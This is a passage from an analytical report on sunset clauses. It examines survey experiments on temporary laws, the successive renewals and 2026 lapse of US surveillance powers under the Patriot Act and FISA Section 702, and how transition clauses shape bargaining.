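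Some evidence suggests that expiry dates help bills to pass. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports an analysis by Fagan and Bilgel of 1,025 randomly selected bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 13 per cent of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5 per cent of the permanent ones. In Israel, *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) found that government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills as a whole, and that the government used the clauses to overcome objections. These comparisons may exaggerate the effect, because bills with time limits can differ from other bills in other ways. For instance, routine spending bills often have time limits and would pass anyway.

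Underhill and Ayres avoided that problem with a randomised experiment. They asked 1,639 US adults about proposed laws on drug overdoses or Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Some participants read about a law with no expiry date, some about one that would end after five years unless Congress renewed it, and some about one that would end unless a government department certified that it had worked. Neither kind of sunset clause raised support overall. Both raised support for conservative laws, mainly because liberals became more willing to accept them, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. The participants were paid online workers, and the study was too small to give firm results for liberals and conservatives separately. Participants also thought that Congress would be less likely to keep an ineffective law if it had an expiry date,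 an expectation Berman considers mistaken.

### Three experiments on temporary measures

Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, tested both parts of the paradox in online surveys of nearly representative samples of Israel's Jewish population. All respondents read about a policy that would let the security service use physical means to interrogate Jewish Israeli citizens in terrorism cases, and said whether they would approve it.

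In the first experiment, the researchers divided 1,206 respondents into groups and varied what they told each group about how long the policy had been in force and how long it would continue. When the policy was new, 59.2 per cent approved it. When it was already in force, 74.8 per cent approved extending it, although nobody had told them whether it worked. Approval did not differ significantly between a policy that had existed for six months and one that had existed for five years. A time limit did not clearly help a new policy either. 60.2 per cent approved a temporary version and 55.0 per cent a permanent one, a gap that chance could explain.

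In the second experiment, with 402 respondents, the researchers looked for a compromise effect. In one group, 53.3 per cent approved the policy for six months, while 52.6 per cent of the other group approved it with no stated time limit. The researchers then offered the second group the six-month version, and 11.2 per cent of the 91 people who had refused the policy accepted it. But some who had approved the unlimited version rejected the temporary one, so only 43.2 per cent of the group approved the policy for six months.

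In the third experiment, 395 respondents saw all the options side by side. A temporary version attracted 43.8 per cent and a permanent one 17.5 per cent, while 38.7 per cent rejected the policy. Motsenok and colleagues conclude that temporary status raises approval when people can compare it with the alternatives. The evidence for this is weaker than the researchers suggest. Total approval was 61.3 per cent, higher than in the second experiment but close to the 59.2 per cent for a new policy in the first. No group chose only between a permanent version and rejection, so many people who picked a temporary version might otherwise have approved a permanent one.

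The options offered affected how long a term people accepted. When the shortest option was six months, 12.6 per cent chose one year, compared with 32.5 per cent when one year was the shortest. Whoever drafts the options can therefore lengthen the term people accept by leaving out the shortest option.

The clearest result is that respondents gave more support to a policy already in force. They may have preferred whatever already existed, or assumed that a policy must have worked if someone wanted to extend it. Either tendency would also protect a permanent law from repeal. The experiment compared extending a policy with adopting a new one, not an expiring law with a permanent one. It therefore supports Berman's claim that temporary measures are hard to remove, but not the idea that they are harder to remove than permanent ones.

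The experiments also covered only one policy, in a country that has long used temporary security measures. The respondents were members of the public answering alone, whereas legislators bargain with each other, hear evidence and face re-election. Motsenok and colleagues cite research in which professionals showed similar biases, but they call for tests with policymakers, other policies and other countries. They tentatively suggest requiring a larger majority to extend a temporary measure, to offset the advantage of already being in force. This would strengthen critics of a power that restricts rights when it comes up for renewal, but it would also make it easier for opponents of a safeguard to let it lapse.

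## Surveillance powers in the United States: what each renewal changed

Two American surveillance powers have come up for renewal often enough to show what expiry dates do in practice. Section 215 of the Patriot Act dates from 2001, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) from 2008. Congress sometimes only moved the expiry date and sometimes rewrote the rules. In 2024 it tightened one part of Section 702 and widened another.

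### What the two powers allowed

Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Senate testimony by the civil liberties lawyer Goitein (2026), it passed the 341-page bill one day after the text appeared, before many members had had time to read it. Section 215 of the act let the government ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order a business to hand over records for an intelligence investigation. The National Security Agency (NSA) came to rely on this section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other and when, but not what anyone said.

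Section 702 lets the government target foreigners outside the United States and compel American companies, such as email providers, to hand over the content of those foreigners' messages. Under ordinary FISA rules, the government must show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that under Section 702, the FISA court approves the government's general procedures for up to a year at a time, rather than individual targets.

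When an American writes to a target, the government collects that message too. Officials can later search the stored messages without a warrant, using an American's name, phone number or email address. The FBI's searches have caused the most controversy, although the bureau receives material on only about 3 per cent of targets.

The power began as a temporary law, the Protect America Act of August 2007, which lapsed after about six months. Congress passed a longer-lasting replacement, including Section 702, in July 2008. *Assessing Surveillance Laws in An Era of Sunset Provisions*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, defended the 2007 law as the natural baseline for judging the new one, and some readers strongly disagreed. The 2008 law was a large expansion compared with the original FISA of 1978, which required a court order for each target. It was a much smaller change from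 the 2007 law, which had already dropped that requirement for people abroad.

The same difficulty affects every later renewal, because the programme keeps growing. The government had 89,138 targets in 2013, according to Goitein, and almost four times as many in 2025 (349,823), according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Legislators can see how far the programme has grown only if they compare it with a fixed baseline, though the increase in targets may reflect more foreign threats.

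### Six renewals and three conditions

The table shows whether each renewal up to 2024 met the three conditions for a real review. It counts the extensions of 2010 and 2011 as one renewal.

| Renewal | New information | Deliberation | Live option | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, 2006 | Some, from a court case on secrecy rules | July 2005 to March 2006 | Yes, to change | Most expiring provisions became permanent; new secrecy rules |
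| Patriot Act, 2010–11 | Little in public | Little | Weak | Later expiry dates |
| Section 702, 2012 | An inspector general's report, but little in public | Limited | Weak | A later expiry date |
| Patriot Act, 2015 | The Snowden disclosures | Two years of public argument | Yes, to change or end | End of bulk collection; new public statistics |
| Section 702, 2018 | Oversight reports, declassified papers, known violations | About ten months | Yes, to change | New rules for searches |
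| Section 702, 2024 | Outside reviews, court opinions, search statistics | More than a year | Yes, to change | Tighter FBI searches; more companies and subjects covered |

Much of the detail on timing comes from *The Virtue of Sunsets?* by Lynch (2017), who had been chief counsel to the House subcommittee that handled these laws. Both houses passed renewal bills in July 2005, and the House approved a final version on 14 December. Then a court case raised doubts about the rules that stopped people from disclosing that the FBI had demanded records from them. After two stopgap extensions, Congress passed the renewal in March 2006, along with a separate bill that added safeguards to the secrecy rules.

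That was a reasonably serious review, but it also made most of the provisions permanent. Only three kept an expiry date: a power to follow a suspect from one phone to another, a "lone wolf" rule for suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to a group, and Section 215.

The next renewals came closest to approval without scrutiny. In February 2010 Congress extended the three provisions for a year without changes. A year later it extended them for three months. On 26 May 2011, with the provisions due to expire at midnight, the Senate turned an unrelated small-business bill into a renewal. The House passed it at 7:56 p.m., and a machine signed it for President Barack Obama, who was abroad. House members had voted on the extensions at least seven times that year, so the number of votes is a poor measure of how much anyone learned.

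The public did not yet know about the bulk collection of phone records. Congressional committees supervised intelligence programmes largely through classified briefings and court opinions, and Lynch says their work does not usually inform the rest of the House and Senate. An expiry date forces every member to vote but doesn't ensure that they have the information they need.

The 2012 renewal of Section 702 was only slightly better. The inspector general of the US Department of Justice (DOJ) issued a report that September on the FBI's use of the power, with seven recommendations. The House approved the renewal the same month, the Senate followed on 28 December, and Obama signed it on the day the law was due to expire. Lauenroth, who defends expiry dates for security powers, accepts that Congress made no major revision.

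### The Snowden disclosures and the 2015 deadline

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the bulk collection of phone records. His disclosures acted as a trigger by reopening the argument over Section 215, but nobody had set a threshold for such a trigger, and the government's own monitoring had not brought the programme to public attention.

Two years passed without a new law. In May 2015, after ten days of filibusters and failed votes in the Senate, the three provisions expired. Two days later the Senate passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk programme, and Obama signed it.

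Lynch believes that without the deadline the argument would have continued and Congress might have left the programme intact. Her view carries some weight because she says at the start of her article that she dislikes expiry dates on intelligence laws. But she oversaw the drafting of the USA Freedom Act, so she had a reason to think well of the result.

Snowden's leaks also exposed surveillance under Section 702, which was not due to expire until the end of 2017. Congress revised it in January 2018, four and a half years after the leaks, and Lauenroth takes the timing as a sign that the expiry date forced Congress to act. The same leaks led to reform of the other law after two years, also around its expiry date.

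The date may also have delayed reform, because critics had a reason to wait for it. The sequence suggests only that neither a deadline nor public information was enough on its own. The 2011 deadline brought no changes while the public still lacked information, and once information was public, no law followed from 2013 to 2015 until a deadline was near.

### New limits in 2018

Congress had much more information about Section 702 in 2017 than in 2012. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, had published a full report on the law in 2014, and the government had released many documents. The NSA had also broken its own rules and, in 2017, stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. The House Judiciary Committee held hearings in March, ten months before the renewal passed.

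The new act required separate rules, approved by the surveillance court, for searches of the stored data. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Before it could resume collecting messages about targets, the government had to notify Congress and normally wait 30 days.

The House passed the renewal by 256 votes to 164 and the Senate by 65 to 34. Lauenroth points out that both majorities fell short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. He suggests that the new limits might never have become law if they had been in a separate bill and the president had vetoed it. The vote totals can't confirm this, because members were voting on the whole package. Some probably opposed it because they wanted stronger limits, and might have voted for the new limits as a separate bill.

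One of the new limits, the court-order rule, had almost no effect. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, describes a September 2021 surveillance court opinion on the rule. By then the FBI had never applied for such an order, even though the Justice Department had reported several violations. Goitein says the bureau never complied in the six years the rule existed. A renewal can therefore meet all three conditions and still produce a safeguard that officials ignore.

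The requirement for separate search rules worked better. In October 2018, the court reviewed these rules and found that the FBI's repeated improper searches made its procedures inconsistent with both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The court might have reached the same finding without the requirement, because it already reviewed the standard for searches as part of another set of rules, and Justice Department lawyers had seen violations rising since about 2016. The renewal at least gave the court a separate document to compare with the FBI's actual searches.

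### Tighter searches and wider reach in 2024

Before the next renewal, the government published an unusual amount of material to defend the power. Lauenroth lists court opinions, internal policies, assessments of searches, and 2023 reports by PCLOB and the president's intelligence advisers. Legislators also knew about serious misuse. FBI staff had run searches on members of Congress, people arrested during the 2020 protests, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

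The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024 passed the House by 273 votes to 147 and the Senate by 60 to 34, and extended the powers for only two years. It required an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve each search of the collected data for an American's information in advance, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department to audit every such search afterwards. It banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It also removed the government's option to resume collecting messages that mention a target but are not to or from one.

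Ending warrantless searches was also a realistic option. An amendment to require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications, with some exceptions, failed in the House by a single vote, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. Ending Section 702 altogether was much less realistic. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) says that 59 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2024 contained information the NSA had obtained under the section.

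RISAA also widened the power. It allowed the government to seek information about the international drug trade, and it authorised searches to vet foreigners applying to travel to the United States. The most disputed change expanded the range of companies the government could compel to help. The definition had covered telephone companies and other communications businesses, and RISAA added any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.

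Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) traces the change to a dispute with one unnamed company. Two courts had ruled that the company's service fell outside the old definition, and Congress responded with language much broader than that case required. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow it in a later bill, but negotiators removed the correction from the final text. The government had promised Congress that it would use the wider definition only in a limited way, which is a weaker safeguard than a narrower definition, and it told PCLOB that it had kept that promise. The staff report repeats that assurance, but the board had too few members to vote on the report.

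The earlier bargaining example shows how an expiry date could help supporters widen a power. Suppose the upper house and the president want to raise the power from 10 to 12, while the lower house wants 6. If the law were permanent, the lower house would reject the increase. But if the power is about to lapse to 0, the lower house would be as far from its ideal with a lapse as with a renewal at 12, so it would accept a renewal just below 12. This closely resembles Berman's paradox, but nobody can show that RISAA's wider definition passed for this reason, because a separate bill might also have succeeded.

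### Why the FBI searched less

Supporters of the 2024 reforms often cite the fall in FBI searches for Americans' data. The table gives the official numbers for each year to the end of November. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the inspector general's review. The figure for 2022 also appears in the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), and the last three figures match ODNI's transparency report.

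| Year to November | Recorded searches | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | The court finds wider violations than it had believed |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | New default excludes Section 702 data; lawyers must approve large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of the new default; approval for politically sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated errors; lawyers must approve every batch |
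| 2024 | 5,518 | RISAA takes effect in April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under RISAA |

Changes in how the FBI counts searches explain some of the fall in the published numbers. According to Just Security, the FBI first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. It then began counting each search term only once a year, however often staff used it, which lowered the 2022 figure to 119,383. The table also uses the lower, revised numbers for earlier years, so this change does not explain the fall shown there.

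The newest figures also leave out some searches. One FBI system had a filter that let staff pick out people who had been in contact with a target and read their messages, and the FBI did not record using it as a search. Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024, and the FBI switched it off early in 2025. Just Security therefore argues that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. The lawyers thought most of the unrecorded searches had probably met the legal standard if the original searches had, because the filter only narrowed the original results. They had no records to check this.

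The official method can also overcount searches about Americans. If one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. The totals are good enough to show a fall from hundreds of thousands to thousands, but they are weaker evidence of the rise from 5,518 to 7,413. The Record reports that the FBI's letter to Congress contained no explanation for that rise.

Court findings are the most likely cause of the largest drop in the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. In November 2020 the surveillance court said that the FBI's misuse was more widespread than it had believed. The attorney general cited that opinion in April 2021 when he ordered the bureau to fix its systems. At the time, the FBI's software included Section 702 data in searches unless staff excluded it, and some staff had searched it without realising. Between June and August 2021 the bureau changed the software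 so that staff had to choose to include the data. It also required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and the number of searches fell sharply late that year.

The court was involved partly because its approval of the government's procedures also expires, after a year at most. Officials must then seek a new approval, which the court can refuse. The Justice Department must also report to the court each violation it discovers, which triggers review between the yearly ones. The court therefore had frequent opportunities to press for changes, while Congress considered the law only every few years.

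RISAA came too late to explain most of the decline. The yearly number fell by about 847,000 between 2020 and 2024, and 94 per cent of that drop had happened by November 2023. The comparison starts from 2020 because one investigation into foreign cyberattacks inflated the 2021 total. Over the next twelve months, the number fell by a further 90 per cent, from 57,094 to 5,518. RISAA was in force for about seven of those months, and its approval rule probably contributed.

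The approaching renewal may also have influenced the FBI before RISAA passed. Officials had known since January 2018 that Section 702 would expire at the end of 2023. Brookings argues that renewals encourage intelligence agencies to obey the rules, because Congress is about to examine their record. The FBI introduced penalties for repeated errors in June 2023 and extended the requirement for lawyers' approval to all batches that September, while Congress was considering the renewal. The deadline is a plausible reason for those steps, but a less plausible one for the new default of 2021, which came more than two years before the deadline.

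The inspector general notes that his office has not analysed why searches declined, and neither have the FBI or the Justice Department's national security lawyers. Witnesses suggested that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline, which some staff called "FISA jail", contributed. ODNI attributes much of the decline to technical controls, new policies and greater caution among staff.

The share of searches that follow the rules is a more direct test of improvement than the fall in their number, which some officials worry has led staff to miss threats. An internal FBI audit found that 82 per cent of searches made between April 2020 and March 2021 met the legal standard. A second audit found 96 per cent for July 2021 to March 2022. PCLOB gives 98.5 per cent for the first months after RISAA, a figure that excludes the unrecorded filter searches. The samples are not strictly comparable,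 since the first two included data from other parts of FISA, but they suggest that much of the improvement came before the 2024 renewal.

### Two readings of the record

Finn (2010) and another legal scholar, John Ip (2013), found that legislatures had renewed anti-terrorism powers with little information or deliberation. Lauenroth (2025) finds that the renewals of Section 702 produced public debate, new evidence and better protection for privacy. They disagree partly because Finn and Ip published before the renewals of 2015, 2018 and 2024, which are the strongest American cases in favour of expiry dates. The extensions of 2010 to 2012 fit Finn and Ip's criticism well.

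Lauenroth's strongest evidence is about government disclosure. In 2023, when officials had to persuade Congress to keep Section 702, they released far more information about it than before. His evidence on debate is weaker. By his count, the national security law website Lawfare published 27 articles with "Section 702" in the title in 2023, compared with five in 2018. That shows more interest among specialists, but not that legislators understood the law better. Revelations that the FBI had misused Section 702 could also have drawn attention to the law without a deadline.

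He accepts that leaks, internal investigations and reports of abuse usually started the major debates, while the approaching expiry made calls for reform more credible. This fits the record better than the view that an expiry date alone produces serious review. Renewals changed the most after someone had exposed a specific problem and the least when the public knew little. With only six renewals to compare, other explanations remain possible, including a decline in trust in the intelligence agencies after 2013.

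Renewals can also provide information that later reviews need. When legislators voted on Section 702 in 2012, they had no public count of how often the FBI searched for Americans' data. ODNI traces its duties to publish surveillance statistics to the acts of 2015, 2018 and 2024. The 2015 act required counts of searches for Americans' data but exempted the FBI. ODNI began publishing the bureau's numbers voluntarily in its report covering 2021, and Congress removed the exemption in 2024.

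## When the date passes: extensions, transition clauses and lapses

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after two stopgap extensions and a series of failed votes, and Congress had not restored it by early December. But the government continued to collect messages because a transition clause kept existing court approvals in force. The effect of an expiry date therefore depends partly on how the law treats activity already under way when legislators miss the date.

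### Two months of votes

The 2024 renewal was due to run out on 20 April 2026. President Donald Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes, but a group of House Republicans wanted stronger privacy protections. House Speaker Mike Johnson postponed a vote twice, then offered them a five-year renewal with harsher penalties for abuse and a warrant provision. According to the Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat* (2026), the House rejected that plan by 220 votes to 200 at 1:22 a.m. on 17 April. Forty-five minutes later, it rejected the 18-month extension by 228 to 197.

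Critics in both parties thought the warrant provision was empty. Democrat Jim McGovern pointed out that the FBI could already seek a warrant when it had probable cause, and that the bill would still let it search the collected messages without one. After the second defeat, the House quickly approved a 10-day extension by voice vote, as PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026) reports.

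On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). The bill required a lawyer's approval and a written justification for searches about Americans, and set prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse. But Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, so the bill had no chance in the Senate, according to Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The Senate sent back a 45-day extension instead, and the House passed it by 261 to 111 on 30 April, hours before the deadline.

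Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of Section 702, agreed to this second stopgap after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to press for the release of a secret surveillance court opinion. The court had approved the programme for another year on 17 March, but the judge had objected to the filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on the raw data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The committee leaders told the administration in a letter that they expected publication within 15 days, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The letter had no legal force, and the administration did not publish the opinion in time. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*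 (Baratta, 2026) reports that it then missed a statutory deadline in September.

### The dispute over Bill Pulte

At the start of June, a longer extension seemed possible. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed three years, and some senators hoped the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, would support it. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had referred some of the president's perceived enemies to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud. Democrats feared he would use intelligence data in the same way, and refused to renew the power unless Trump withdrew the appointment.

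On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a long-term renewal. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) lists seven Republicans who voted against the motion and one Democrat who voted for it. Six days later the House rejected an extension to 2 July by 218 votes to 198. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that 19 Republicans voted against the extension and seven Democrats voted for it. Both houses then left Washington, and the law expired the next day. The House was away until the week of 22 June.

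The dispute over Pulte cannot explain all of this, since the April defeats came more than six weeks before Trump chose him. In June, either source of opposition was large enough to decide the result. The motion would have passed by 54 to 45 if the seven Republican senators had voted the other way. It would have passed by 50 to 49 if three Democrats had, although opponents could still have blocked the bill later with a filibuster. Common Dreams reported that Goitein, the civil liberties lawyer, welcomed the Senate vote but acknowledged that some senators had switched sides because of Pulte. In the House, the short extension would have had a majority of 217 to 199 if the 19 Republicans had switched their votes.

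### Why collection continued

Section 702 depended on yearly approvals from the surveillance court. Each approval covered a certification in which the attorney general and the director of national intelligence set out the programme's procedures. While the approval was in force, the government could issue directives that compelled companies to help.

The 2008 act that created Section 702 provided for its automatic repeal but also included a transition clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order, authorisation or directive in force at the time of repeal continues until its own expiry date. The court's oversight and companies' protection from lawsuits also continue. The court approved the latest certification on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the repeal.

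After that, the ordinary FISA rules will generally apply, so the government will need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target. With almost 350,000 targets in 2025, the agencies could not realistically move the whole programme to that system, and many targets would probably not qualify. The attorney general can approve some surveillance without a court order for up to a year, but mainly of channels that only foreign powers use. The surveillance must also be very unlikely to pick up Americans' messages.

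On 6 June two Republican committee chairs, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order might not be lawful for surveillance inside the United States, which Congress passed FISA to control. If it worked, though, it would make the expiry date much less effective, because the executive could replace an expired power without Congress.

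The repeal also removed a safeguard, because all of Title VII of FISA expired, including Section 702. Other sections of the title required the government to get individual court orders before targeting Americans abroad. Orders already in force under those sections also continue, but the requirement is no longer in the statute.

### Would companies keep helping?

Supporters of renewal doubted that the transition clause would be enough. Senate Majority Leader John Thune warned that the programme would "go dark". Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said no court had tested the theory that a certification could outlast the statute. His Republican counterpart, Rick Crawford, worried that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. Jim Jordan, another senior Republican, however, expected the programme to continue.

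Civil liberties groups considered the danger exaggerated. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) argued that companies had no incentive to refuse, because the law still protected them if they complied and they faced fines of at least $250,000 a day if they did not. It also cited a 2008 case in which Yahoo refused to obey a directive after the Protect America Act had lapsed. The surveillance court ruled that the directive was still valid and ordered Yahoo to comply.

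The civil liberties groups have the stronger legal argument. The transition clause expressly preserves the protection that Crawford thought would disappear, and the Yahoo ruling dealt with very similar wording. Himes had a narrower point, since that ruling concerned an earlier statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appeal court upheld the result without addressing whether the lower court still had jurisdiction after the lapse.

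A company could still cause a brief interruption by challenging a directive. In *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, former NSA general counsel Glenn Gerstell told NPR that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk. Goitein replied that the court has 30 days to resolve such a challenge and would probably need less.

The evidence on the practical effects of lapses is mixed but mostly reassuring. In February 2008, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence told Congress that some companies had reduced their cooperation after the Protect America Act lapsed, but they soon reported that cooperation had resumed. Section 702 also lapsed for a few hours in April 2024. Demand Progress' *Memo* (2026) cites a Lawfare article that found no public report of a gap in collection, though such a short lapse doesn't prove much. The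 2026 lapse was longer, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary published on 4 December, reports that collection did not stop.

Demand Progress, which campaigns for stronger privacy protections, called the April deadline "fake" because it would end the statute but not the programme. It also said that Congress has real leverage to win reforms only at renewal. Both claims can be true only if that leverage comes mainly from the March 2027 deadline, when the surveillance itself would have to stop.

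### Earlier lapses

Transition clauses have had different effects in other lapses, depending partly on whether they set a second deadline.

| Lapse | What could continue | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Protect America Act, February 2008 | Existing authorisations, for up to a year from approval | Passed a replacement in July 2008 |
| Patriot Act provisions, June 2015 | Investigations begun before the lapse | Passed a new law after two days |
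| Patriot Act provisions, March 2020 | Investigations begun before the lapse, with no end date | Had not renewed them by late 2026 |
| Section 702, April 2024 | Existing certifications | Renewed the power within hours |
| Section 702, June 2026 | Existing certifications, until March 2027 | Had not renewed the power by early December |

The 2008 lapse most closely resembles the one in 2026. Congress had already passed a 15-day stopgap, and the two houses disagreed over whether to protect telephone companies from lawsuits for past surveillance. The earliest authorisations would have started to expire in August 2008, a year after the act took effect, and Congress passed the replacement in July. This second deadline probably encouraged a decision, although legislators had other reasons to settle the dispute before an election.

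During the 2015 lapse, the NSA shut down its bulk collection of phone records because the clause for older investigations did not clearly protect a programme that collected records about almost everyone. The USA Freedom Act then let bulk collection resume for 180 days while the agency and the phone companies prepared a replacement system. Congress had already decided to end the programme, so this transition clause gave them time to carry out that decision, whereas the one in Section 702 gave Congress time to decide.

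Section 215 and the two related powers expired again in March 2020. Each house passed a version of a renewal bill, but the House abandoned the final vote after Trump threatened a veto. For new investigations, the power to obtain business records went back to covering only a few kinds of business, such as hotels, car rental firms and storage companies. But the government could still use the wider power in investigations that had begun before the expiry date, or for offences that had occurred before it.

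That exception has no fixed end. An investigation of a foreign spy agency can stay open for decades, so the old power may remain available where investigators want it most. Its reach should shrink as older cases close, but Congress faces no second deadline to settle the matter, which may help explain why the lapse has lasted more than six years. It may also have lasted because Section 215 mattered less once bulk collection had ended, and officials could manage without it.

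### Spending after expiry

US federal spending is an example of expiry dates having almost no consequences. Congress usually passes one law to authorise a programme and another to fund it. Many authorisations last only a few years so that committees will re-examine the programme. Congress can still fund a programme after its authorisation expires. House rules generally forbid this, but the House routinely waives them.

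The Congressional Budget Office found that about $516 billion of funding in the 2024 fiscal year was for activities with expired authorisations. The largest was veterans' health care, whose authorisation ran out in 1998. Nobody expects Congress to close veterans' hospitals because a committee missed a deadline, so the deadline puts little pressure on the committee.

In practice, the expiry dates of these programmes work only as review clauses. Congress still gives the programmes some scrutiny because it has to approve their money each year, but a budget vote can easily leave their purpose and legal terms unexamined.

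### Hard stops and long transitions

A hard stop, where all activity ends on the expiry date, makes the threat of a lapse real. It also makes stopgap extensions attractive, because they let both sides put off a lapse without conceding anything. Congress passed two for Section 702 in April 2026, and two before it renewed the Patriot Act in March 2006. A stopgap is useful when something specific will happen in the extra time, such as negotiators finishing a nearly agreed bill or a court releasing an opinion. Otherwise legislators may reach the next date with the same information and the same disagreement. The 45-day extension was meant to bring new information, but the administration failed to provide it and faced no consequences.

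A long transition clause has the opposite weakness, because it reduces the pressure on both sides to decide. In the earlier bargaining example, the lower house wanted a power with a scope of 6 but preferred the full version, at 10, to a lapse at 0, so it could not credibly threaten to let the power end. With a transition clause, the scope stays at 10 for the time being whether or not the power is renewed. The lower house can safely refuse to renew and wait for a better offer, but the power's supporters keep everything they have, so they are in no hurry to make one.

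A lapse is also easier to tolerate if the work can be done another way, which for an AI delegation would mean having people who can still do the task. A transition clause can give an organisation time to rebuild that capacity. If the organisation uses the time only to keep the delegation running, it will face the same problem when the clause runs out.

The length of the transition can also be arbitrary. The surveillance court approved new certifications within weeks of the expiry dates in both 2024 and 2026. If its last approval had been 11 months old on 12 June, the clause would have kept the programme going for only about a month. Officials who can renew an approval shortly before the law expires can lengthen their own transition. The approvals come every year, so the timing may have been a coincidence. A fixed period, such as the 180 days of 2015, would still give officials less room to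 extend the transition this way.

### Reassessment or bargaining failure?

The 2026 process only partly met the conditions for a real review. Legislators had new information, including the classified court opinion, but the public could not read it. Legislators negotiated for months, yet the House voted on the five-year plan in the middle of the night, and McGovern complained that members had only just received the text. The Brennan Center objected that leaders had repeatedly put forward bills without allowing amendments.

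The lapse proved that the power could be ended, but few of the legislators who caused the lapse wanted to end it. Warner voted against the June bill but supports the programme. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he wanted a version that protected both liberty and security. Some campaigners went further. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that Congress should either require warrants or let Section 702 lapse.

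The lapse was therefore mainly a bargaining failure. Most members of both houses probably preferred some form of renewal, but they could not agree on its terms, and the dispute over Pulte made agreement harder. The law's merits also mattered, because the April defeats came largely from a disagreement over warrants, which is the kind of question an expiry date should bring to a vote. Pulte led the intelligence office only briefly, but Congress still had not renewed the law by November, after the dispute over him had ended. Either the disagreement over privacy was enough to prevent a deal, or the transition clause had removed the urgency.

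Democrats won control of both houses in the November elections, and the new Congress will have about ten weeks between taking office in January and the end of the certification. Himes, who wants a renewal, expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". He and Warner have therefore pushed for a vote before the old Congress leaves, a deadline that is not in any statute. The attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA have also asked Congress to renew the power, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump officials urge renewal of warrantless spying law*.

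One plan is to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Mike Rounds described this strategy to Politico. Demand Progress and 26 other groups opposed the plan in a letter of 12 November (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). On 18 November negotiators from the two houses had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702, and the summary of 4 December reported no later decision.

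If Congress attached the renewal of Section 702 to the defence bill, a legislator willing to let Section 702 end would have to vote against the whole bill. Critics would lose most of the bargaining power that the expiry date gave them, and Congress could restore the surveillance power without a separate vote on whether to require warrants.

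## Temporary laws, emergency powers and state agencies

Most expiring measures attract less attention than Section 702, and the quality of their renewal depends heavily on who prepares the review, who decides, and whether either also uses the power. Israel's temporary laws, emergency powers in the United States and Britain, and Texas state agencies differ on all these points.

| Measure | Who prepares the review | Who decides | If the deciders do nothing |
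|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli temporary laws | Usually the ministry responsible | Parliament, or ministers with its approval | The law lapses |
| US national emergencies | The president's staff | The president, once a year | The emergency ends, but inaction by Congress keeps it going |
| UK Coronavirus Act | Ministers | The House of Commons, every six months | The powers continue until their final expiry date |
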